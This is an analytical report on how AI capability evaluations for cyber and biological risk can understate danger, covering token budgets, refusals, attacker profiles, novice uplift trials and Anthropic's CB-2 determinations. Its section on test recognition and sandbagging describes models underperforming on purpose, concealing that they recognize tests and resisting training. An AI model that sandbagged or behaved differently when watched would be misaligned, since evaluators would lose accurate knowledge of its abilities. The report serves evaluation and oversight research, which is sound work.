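A small token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of the simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A serious attack is probably more like that network than a half-hour puzzle, so a capped test is least reliable on the tasks that matter most.

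On AISI's cyber tasks, success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times (log₂ 25) over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, doubling again to 100 million tokens would take the model to about 35%.

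To see whether evaluators stopped too early, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score was still rising at the cap:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and they call anything below 1 weak growth. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million is gaining 10 points per tenfold increase, so its score of 43% is well short of what it can do. An assessor can often calculate the growth rate from existing logs in an afternoon. A flat curve is less conclusive, because a missing tool or some other limit in the test may have stalled the model.

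Tests can also underestimate a model by not telling it whether its answers are correct. McFadyen and colleagues gave the model this feedback in half of their runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. People who attack a computer usually find out quickly whether they have succeeded, so a cyber test without feedback puts the model at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have in a real attack. In laboratory work, where results may take weeks, a test without feedback may be closer to reality.

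The effect of tools can be larger still. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) asked models 31 questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company. Claude Fable 5 earned 88% of the points when it could search the company's logs and 15% when it had only the questions. This is an extreme case, since nobody can investigate logs without seeing them, but an assessor who judges a practical skill by a written quiz is doing something similar.

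### Refusals and further training

In a table of scores, a model that refused looks the same as one that tried and failed. Kassianik and colleagues also ran models three times on each of 39 hacking challenges, or 117 runs per model, and counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused every time and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 times and scored 9.4%, so it solved the challenge in all 11 other runs.

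Sol's score rose by 78 points, to 87.2%, after the researchers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, and Sol's score on the questions about logs did fall, from 91.4% to 78.8%. Even so, fewer refusals probably account for most of the 78-point rise.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, found the same problem in biology. They gave 61 legitimate tasks from published research to 16 combinations of model and scaffold, which refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks. Most of the refusals came from filters that the provider runs separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined only 4%. An evaluator who searches the transcripts for apologies from the model would miss most of these refusals.

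Outside testers who use the public version of a model are especially likely to make this error. A developer can test a version that almost never refuses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage from OpenAI's framework that calls for using such a version, along with the best available scaffolds.

Attackers can also train a model further if they can download it. Before OpenAI released its downloadable model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to do what a skilled and well-funded attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). On one test, which asks for long answers about biological threats, the release model scored 0 because it refused to answer. They trained it to stop refusing, to use the web better and to handle biology problems. It then scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, though it still did worse than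 experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The same approach achieved little in cybersecurity. The model had never refused those tasks, and it seldom found anything useful on the web. Its small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues tried several other techniques, and none added more than four points.

None of this changed OpenAI's conclusion. The retrained model did worse than an earlier model, o3, on almost all of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold. So a score can go from zero to better than an expert's without changing the determination. But any error in the determination about o3 carries over to gpt-oss through this comparison. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that better scaffolds or more training data might have drawn out more capability.

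### Proxy tasks and saturated tests

Even with good elicitation, a test that gives credit only for a complete attack will score a model at zero if it can do every step but one. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss and o3 on simulated networks, and every model scored 0% unless it had hints. That score may be about right for an attacker working entirely alone with the model, but some attackers could supply the missing step themselves, and for them the result with hints is more relevant. AISI partly avoids this problem on The Last Ones by counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes.

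Assessors may also test a step that attackers can do without help and leave out the one that usually stops them. After its extra training, gpt-oss looked like an expert on written questions but fell short on laboratory protocols. This is reassuring only if the protocols are the real obstacle for attackers, and no test score can establish that. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at each part of a task might learn what it lacks from the material it works with during the task. Narrow failures on every part are therefore weaker evidence of inability than they appear.

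A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose gpt-oss and o3 had both scored 99% on every test. OpenAI couldn't have used those scores to show that gpt-oss was no better than o3, because a much more capable model would also have scored about 99%.

This has happened to part of AISI's cyber testing. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models, and says that this understates what they can do.

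The strongest models have a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task AISI described in that set would take an expert 12 hours, so the higher figure seems to be an extrapolation. An assessor who uses the two-hour figure to measure ability, instead of to rank models, will underestimate the horizon by a factor of about seven.

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR said that AI companies were implicitly relying on low scores to justify their releases. The article's examples include a biology benchmark from July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. A high score on such a test doesn't mean a model is dangerous, but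 the developer then needs harder tests or a different argument for the model's safety.

### Models that recognize a test or underperform on purpose

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognized a test, so reading the transcripts isn't enough to detect this recognition.

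It is less clear how much difference this makes. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the error could go either way, because a model may behave well because it is being watched or badly because it has noticed that the scenario is simulated. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested, and Anthropic described the effects in Sonnet 5 as modest so far.

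Nearly all of this evidence is about how models behave rather than how well they perform, and a model on its best behavior may still solve every problem it can. The worrying possibility for a capability determination is sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice a model deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find out which models these were, and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly accused all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by declaring them all honest.

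Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both underperforming models to full performance. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement is weak evidence that a model was hiding ability. But assessors only want to know what the model can do, so they can use the higher score without deciding why the first one was low.

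This remedy did not work when the demonstrations were of other tasks. The two models underperformed because researchers had trained them to, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might be harder to restore to full performance. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could resist the training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can demonstrate a task that no person knows how to do. This is a bigger problem for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, than for CB-1.

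Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models if they tried to sandbag. Assessors should therefore give sandbagging a lower prior than a small budget or miscounted refusals. In a pre-mortem, they should still ask whether anyone briefly trained the model on the test tasks and checked its score again.

### Gains after the determination

OpenAI's framework treats any one-off elicitation attempt as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in use, because tools and techniques keep improving. Project Naptime's scaffold, for example, produced a later gain without changing GPT-4 Turbo itself.

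The developer may also change the model, and a finding about an earlier version would not cover a later one. AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The later one completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but the first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to explain that way.

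As tokens get cheaper, attackers can also afford larger token budgets, and a developer can allow for this with a safety margin. Suppose that a model gains 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles, as in AISI's illustration, and that the developer expects the price of tokens to fall to an eighth of today's before it next tests the model. The same money will then buy three more doublings, which add about 16 points. If a score of 50% would put the model at the threshold, the developer should treat 34% as the limit today. A real developer would have to measure its own model's rate, since the gain per doubling could be near zero in one domain and large in another.

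Such a margin covers steady improvement but not jumps. The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points at the first attempt, about four times the margin in the example. Barnett and Thiergart object more fundamentally to what early company policies called a "safety buffer". The idea was that milder abilities would appear first, giving developers warning and time to prepare for the dangerous ones. But the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, and a better scaffold might bring out both at once.

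Safety margins based on small token budgets are also probably too thin, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that measures progress with the smaller budget will underestimate the next model.

### Can strong elicitation overstate the danger?

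Assessors can reasonably argue that expert evaluators with large budgets will get more out of a model than most attackers would. Some of the experiments above were very generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, but an attacker without an answer key has to decide which answer to use. When they scored only the first or only the last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

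Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's own training methods. A novice could not have put together some of their training data. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them.

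A test can also overstate ability if the answers have leaked into the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points on Kassianik and colleagues' questions about the fictional company without seeing any of the logs. The questions had been public for years, so the model's training data probably included some of the answers.

These objections apply much less to gains from larger budgets. An attacker needs no special skill to let a model run for longer, and each run costs only about $10. Retraining a model does take skill, but if the model is downloadable, only one person has to do it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. If only the developer can retrain a model, the evaluators have an advantage over attackers until someone steals or leaks it.

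Assessors could report several scores instead of arguing about whether the elicitation was realistic: one for the public version on a budget of a few dollars, one with a much larger budget, and one after expert retraining. If the model does well on a few dollars, the finding that it is below the threshold is seriously in doubt. A finding about amateurs may still be correct if the model does well only after a million dollars of retraining, as long as no one gives amateurs the retrained model.

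## How can the assessment have pictured the wrong attacker?

Evaluators can draw out everything a model can do and still reach a wrong determination if they pictured the wrong attacker. They use their attacker profile to choose whom to recruit, which tasks to set and how good a result must be to count as dangerous. If the profile describes an amateur, they give a task to amateurs, let half of them use the model, and compare the two halves. That comparison is almost useless for judging how much the model would help an expert team, because experts can already do most of what the amateurs struggle with. For that, the evaluators would need much harder tasks that test whether the model can replace a specialist the team doesn't have.

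Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers both sorts of attacker. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes individuals or small groups with limited resources. For novel weapons, it assumes moderately resourced attackers, such as a team with expert backing, and calls this threat model "inherently uncertain". The Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly distinguishes risk from diffusion, where a dangerous ability spreads to more people, from risk from amplification, where capable people can do more.

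### One set of scores, two conclusions

Suppose an attack has two stages, planning and hands-on work, and both must succeed. In tests, the model gets the planning right 80% of the time, but its guidance is good enough for the hands-on work only 10% of the time (both numbers are invented). Attackers use the model for a stage if it is better at that stage than they are.

| Attacker | Planning, alone | Hands-on work, alone | Success without the model | Success with the model |
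|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Technician | 10% | 80% | 8% | 64% |
| Specialist | 90% | 90% | 81% | 81% |

If the threshold is giving someone who would probably fail alone a better-than-even chance of success, the model is below it for the novice and above it for the technician. More testing of the model would not reveal the problem, because its scores are the same whichever attacker uses it.

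A developer can also overlook the technician by measuring uplift as a ratio. The technician's chance of success rises by 56 percentage points and the novice's by only 7.5. But the novice's chance rises 16-fold and the technician's 8-fold, so the developer will think it has already tested the more worrying attacker.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from an AI model than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts in a neighboring field may also use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge.

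### Attackers that a profile can leave out

Experts may still need a model if they lack any of the skills a project requires, but assessors sometimes leave them out on the grounds that experts don't need one. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes several groups that developed conventional weapons. They already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, and they used Claude to write the software. One cell in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers, with separate copies for coding, research and review, though its field test appears to have failed. An assessor who asked only whether Claude could teach an amateur to build a weapon would have missed these groups.

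A lone attacker has to be adequate at every stage, whereas a small group can divide the work and needs only one capable person for each. A group can also try several approaches at once. If each novice has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan, five working independently have a 41% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), although they still have to recognize it. But a group is easier to catch, since any member may talk.

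The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts and to multiple attackers. An attacker with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If 50 attackers try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same. A threat model that considers a single attempt by a typical attacker gives 2%. But the 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and someone who keeps failing because of the same misunderstanding gains little from trying again. Fifty people are therefore more worrying than one person with 50 attempts, unless that person learns from the failures, which a model might help them do.

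Assessors can also underestimate how much computing attackers can get. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An attacker profile that assumes amateurs have only a few dollars' worth of computing would not fit people who use someone else's account.

Assessors can easily forget insiders because many safety arguments depend on materials and equipment being hard to obtain. A laboratory employee already has both, as well as colleagues to ask. Some insiders may not know what they are contributing to. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An insider like this who questions a model may have no bad intentions for an assessor or a safety filter to detect.

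Finally, a developer usually assesses its own model, while attackers can combine several. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how biosecurity researchers used to separate two risks, that language models would make existing knowledge accessible to novices and that specialized biological models would let experts design more dangerous pathogens. GovAI thinks this division is breaking down because language-model agents can now operate the specialized models. An assessor should therefore check whether a language model can run biological design tools before clearing it for being poor at biological design. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers this combination.

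Comparing a new model with a rival's leaves out an attacker who uses both. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices more than another model, Kimi K3, in writing a plan to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. That is a reasonable way to find out what the release of Beam adds for someone who would otherwise use Kimi K3, but it doesn't measure what someone could do with both models.

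### Is practical know-how beyond a model's reach?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through experience and can't easily put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Assessors have a reason to discount high scores on written tests, because an attacker who knows all the answers may still fail in the laboratory without it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access, and that information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm.

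*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that this reliance on tacit knowledge is a mistake that gives developers a false sense of security. Its main example is the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about the paper, he had no real scientific training, learned largely from online sources and solved a series of practical problems. Brent and McKelvey consider this work more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

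They break down what others call tacit knowledge into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can describe these in words. To test this, they asked three models from 2024 to guide them through a procedure that also applies to dangerous viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon. The June 2025 version of the paper adds that common benchmarks overlook the help models give to people already skilled.

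The bomb case disproves the claim that nobody can succeed without formal training, but it can't show how often such people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who did, and most of those who give up or fail leave no record. He also succeeded without a language model. If a determined amateur can learn this much from the internet, the barrier is lower than assessors thought, but a model may also make less difference.

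A different weakness of the conversations with models is that nobody tried to carry out the instructions. A specialist can confirm that a description is accurate, but a novice may misread it, skip a step that seemed unimportant or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Testing whether novices can follow the instructions requires having them try in a laboratory.

### What trials with novices found

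In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone and without instruction on five harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

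Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a much larger increase is unlikely. People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

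The trial's finding of no significant difference is only weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial offers some evidence for both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it. In DNA assembly, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, which are errors in knowledge that people can write down. These results support Brent and McKelvey's view that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than assessors think. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that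 beginners need to see a technique, not just read about it. Newer models will probably make fewer errors in DNA assembly, so a developer can't count on those errors to stop the next group of novices.

The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker might have to obtain, but it didn't let them work in groups or study at home, as an attacker might. Anthropic gives a science or engineering degree as an example of the background it has in mind for CB-1, but many biology graduates would have had too much laboratory experience to take part. Even the largest trial of this kind therefore leaves out some of the people the CB-1 threshold covers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more from the models, but hardly any participants had much experience. They warn against using their results as a worst-case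 estimate.

On digital tasks, models helped novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several models at once answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

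Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which weakens the comparison. Assignment to groups was also only partly random, and ten participants alternated between working with and without models. But the models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so someone who knew when to trust them would probably have scored higher.

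The two studies are compatible, because models from 2025 helped novices answer questions, but novices with those answers still mostly failed at the bench. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants could use o3, but it wasn't enough. They lacked laboratory skill, which the technician in the invented example already has. None of these studies compared experienced laboratory workers at the bench with and without a model, so none can support a determination about them. Reflection's trial can't either, since it involved novices and excluded laboratory work, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

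Even a much larger effect on novices might raise the overall risk less than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is only a judgment, but it suggests they expect much of the risk to depend on something other than novices' laboratory skills.

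### Who actually misused the models

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons as well as medicine. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries.

Anthropic found it hard to keep the scientists out. One platform served dozens of life-science researchers in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Some had links to military institutions. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on a dangerous virus. The research group probably had samples of the virus. Claude Opus 5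 took about an hour to draft a third user's entire grant application for work at a state-associated laboratory.

These people are very different from the individuals with limited resources who Anthropic assumed would pursue known weapons. They resemble the expert-backed teams it assumed would pursue novel ones, but several had state support, which may go well beyond "moderately resourced". They also had laboratories, used intermediaries to hide their identity and could turn to a second model when the first refused. In two of the cases, Anthropic's safety filter let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended, because the filter was built to keep novices away from known weapons and these were experts working on new compounds. The attacker profile used for the tests had also shaped the safeguards.

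The cases are better evidence of who wants the models than of how much the models helped. Because of safeguards, the researcher who sent thousands of messages could use only Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that those models gave mostly clerical help. The cases are also not a typical sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. When it searched 30 days of activity for more, it looked at institutions linked to adversarial states, where one would expect scientists rather than amateurs. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases may include no novices only because the filter stopped them. Still, the cases are enough to refute an assessor's claim that experts wouldn't bother with a chatbot.

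In the September report, Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can't say the same of its current models. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

In cybersecurity, an assessment could have pictured an attacker who was too skilled. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the setup. An activist with stolen keys and several unconnected criminals each ran campaigns against multiple victims. According to Anthropic, such campaigns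 would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Assessors who concluded from the November report that only a state could organize such an attack would have been right for less than a year, so attacker profiles need a review date, as test scores do.

### How wide should the profile be?

Assessors can fairly object that a challenger can always give the imagined attackers more skill, money and patience until they succeed. Any model, or even a public library, would count as dangerous by that method.

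Adding skill does not have this effect if the determination is about uplift. The specialist in the invented example succeeds 81% of the time with or without the model, so if a challenger assumes attackers that skilled, the model makes no difference to their success rate. The attackers who matter have everything they need except something the model can supply. This also rules out some state programs, which may already employ all the specialists they need, though a model could still save them time.

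Numbers and persistence are harder to limit, because with enough attempts even a tiny chance of success becomes a near certainty, so the assessors need to estimate how many such attackers there are. In the example, the model adds as much to one technician's chance of success as to the chances of seven or eight novices combined. Technicians therefore account for more of the added risk if there is more than one for every eight novices among would-be attackers, and for less if there is only one for every hundred. Each trait that a challenger adds also makes the attacker rarer. If one would-be attacker in 50 works in a suitable laboratory, and one in 20 of those would persist for a year, only one in 1,000 meets both conditions.

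Nobody knows these proportions well, but a challenger who proposes a new attacker can at least say what that attacker lacks, how the model would supply it and why such people probably exist. There is some evidence for state programs. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programs. If a challenger can't point to similar evidence, the assessors can record the proposed attacker as a possibility without changing the determination.

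Accepting only attackers already caught misusing a model would be too strict. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had publicly shared evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform before the September report. Until then, assessors following such a rule would have dismissed those scientists as speculation. A close historical parallel should be enough, and the Soviet program had provided one decades earlier.

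## What would the exercise find in a published determination?

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. In September it reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published much of its evidence both times, and outside reviewers criticized the second determination later that month. There is no sign that anyone held a pre-mortem on either determination, but the published evidence is detailed enough to infer what one might have found.

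The general-release versions, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, are the same models with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity.

### The June determination

Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed the model near the threshold. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". But it thought the model was too weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most kinds of world-class expert.

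The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a tabletop exercise, in which teams only plan. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams included a plant disease specialist, and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

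This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because generalists would have taken the first two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) even if all six teams had been equally good. Anthropic also reports no results for teams working without the model. Without that comparison, generalists doing as well as specialists could mean either that the model made specialist knowledge unnecessary or that the task never needed much of it.

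Several red-teamers also said that Mythos 5 had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

However, the model rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new. It carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and it missed how errors compound over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores, because in its experience models do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

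Alongside the model's weaknesses, Anthropic lists as a limitation that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. This is a gap in the evidence, not a weakness of the model. The reviewers may have liked designs that would fail or dismissed designs that would work.

### The September determination

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes modest gains over Mythos 5 and no significant improvement in the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. It also describes two more weaknesses: Mythos 5.1 sometimes misreports what published studies found, and it gives confident estimates that turn out to be guesses.

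Experts rated Mythos 5.1's uplift from 0 to 4, where 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 is like consulting a world-leading one. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given a 4 to any model they tested.

Anthropic also repeated the tabletop exercise with five teams. The two specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist plans from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists had done worse than the generalists in June, and the model had, if anything, improved since then. With so few teams, the ranking probably depends more on who is in them than on the model.

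The automated tests did little to support the determination, because Mythos 5.1 did well on them. In one, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives measurements of RNA sequences but isn't told what they measure. It must predict the measurements for other sequences and design new sequences that score higher. Dyno gave the same test to 57 people from the top of the US job market for this work. On average, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of these people at design and above the 90th at prediction. Anthropic considers such skill necessary but not sufficient for designing something novel.

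The determination therefore depends mainly on what experts thought of the model's ideas and judgment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, describes the CB-2 evaluations as "largely vibe checks", because models keep saturating the formal tests. Its author is content with this as long as the people involved act responsibly, and thinks Anthropic largely has, but considers such checks a poor basis for regulation.

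The experts generally tested an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They did not test the final model. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version had somewhat worse ideas and judgment than the final one. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so it kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

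### What the outside reviewers found

The reviewers worked from the public evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

The reviewers thought the determination depended too much on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemistry. They were also concerned that nobody outside Anthropic had published an assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Outsiders took part in the testing. Dyno graded the RNA test, and a company called Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise with Anthropic. But Anthropic drew the conclusion, and some of the evidence is not public. The reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see all of it and ask follow-up questions, as the biosecurity organization SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

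In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi makes the related complaint that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's August report but did not do so.

The reviewers' most specific objection was that people had more resources than the model on the RNA test, which they estimated at 2 to 10 times as much. People could spend up to two or three hours on the test, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. On those figures alone, a person's two to three hours would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The reviewers' estimate is lower, presumably because it includes the model's other costs, such as the processor.

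A team that could afford to develop a novel weapon could spend far more than a few hundred dollars on tokens, so equal spending would be the wrong standard. The relevant measure is how much the score rises with a larger budget, which the reviewers asked Anthropic to publish.

Anthropic had already run a partial version of that experiment, which the reviewers did not discuss. It gave Mythos 5.1 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight reports on earlier attempts by an older model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its score under the standard conditions was not its limit. But Anthropic provided the larger budget and the reports together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

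The reviewers also complained that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since at least May 28, about three months before the release. The system cards for two models released in between, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, list the same two automated tests. However, Anthropic had added more sensitive measures to the RNA test in June. A more serious problem is that neither automated test measures original ideas or strategic judgment, which are now the main basis for placing the model below the threshold.

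Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review.

### The criticisms as failure stories

The review was a critique rather than a pre-mortem, because the reviewers never supposed that harm had occurred. They asked whether the evidence supported the determination and concluded that it probably did.

The table reconstructs the stories challengers might have written if an organizer had told them that a well-resourced team had used Mythos 5.1 to develop and deploy a novel weapon, and would have failed without it. The first four stories are adapted from the reviewers' criticisms, and the last three from Anthropic's statements.

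| Failure story | Premise it breaks | Evidence for it | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers got much more out of the model than the few experts who rated it | A small panel's ratings reflect what the model can do for a skilled team | One chemist rated the model 0 and two rated it as a knowledgeable specialist | Have a much larger panel rate the model on the same tasks |
| The attackers spent far more on tokens than the evaluators had | The RNA scores are close to the model's limit | Scores rose with more time, more tokens and earlier reports | Repeat the test with several larger budgets and no reports |
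| The model could produce original ideas, but no test measured this well | The existing tests would have revealed the ability | Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May, and the two it has do not cover this ability | Give the model and leading specialists a harmless open problem, and have judges rank the ideas blind |
| Anthropic misread mixed evidence | The assessors weighed the evidence correctly | No outsider has published a determination based on all of it | Have outsiders reach their own determination before they see Anthropic's |
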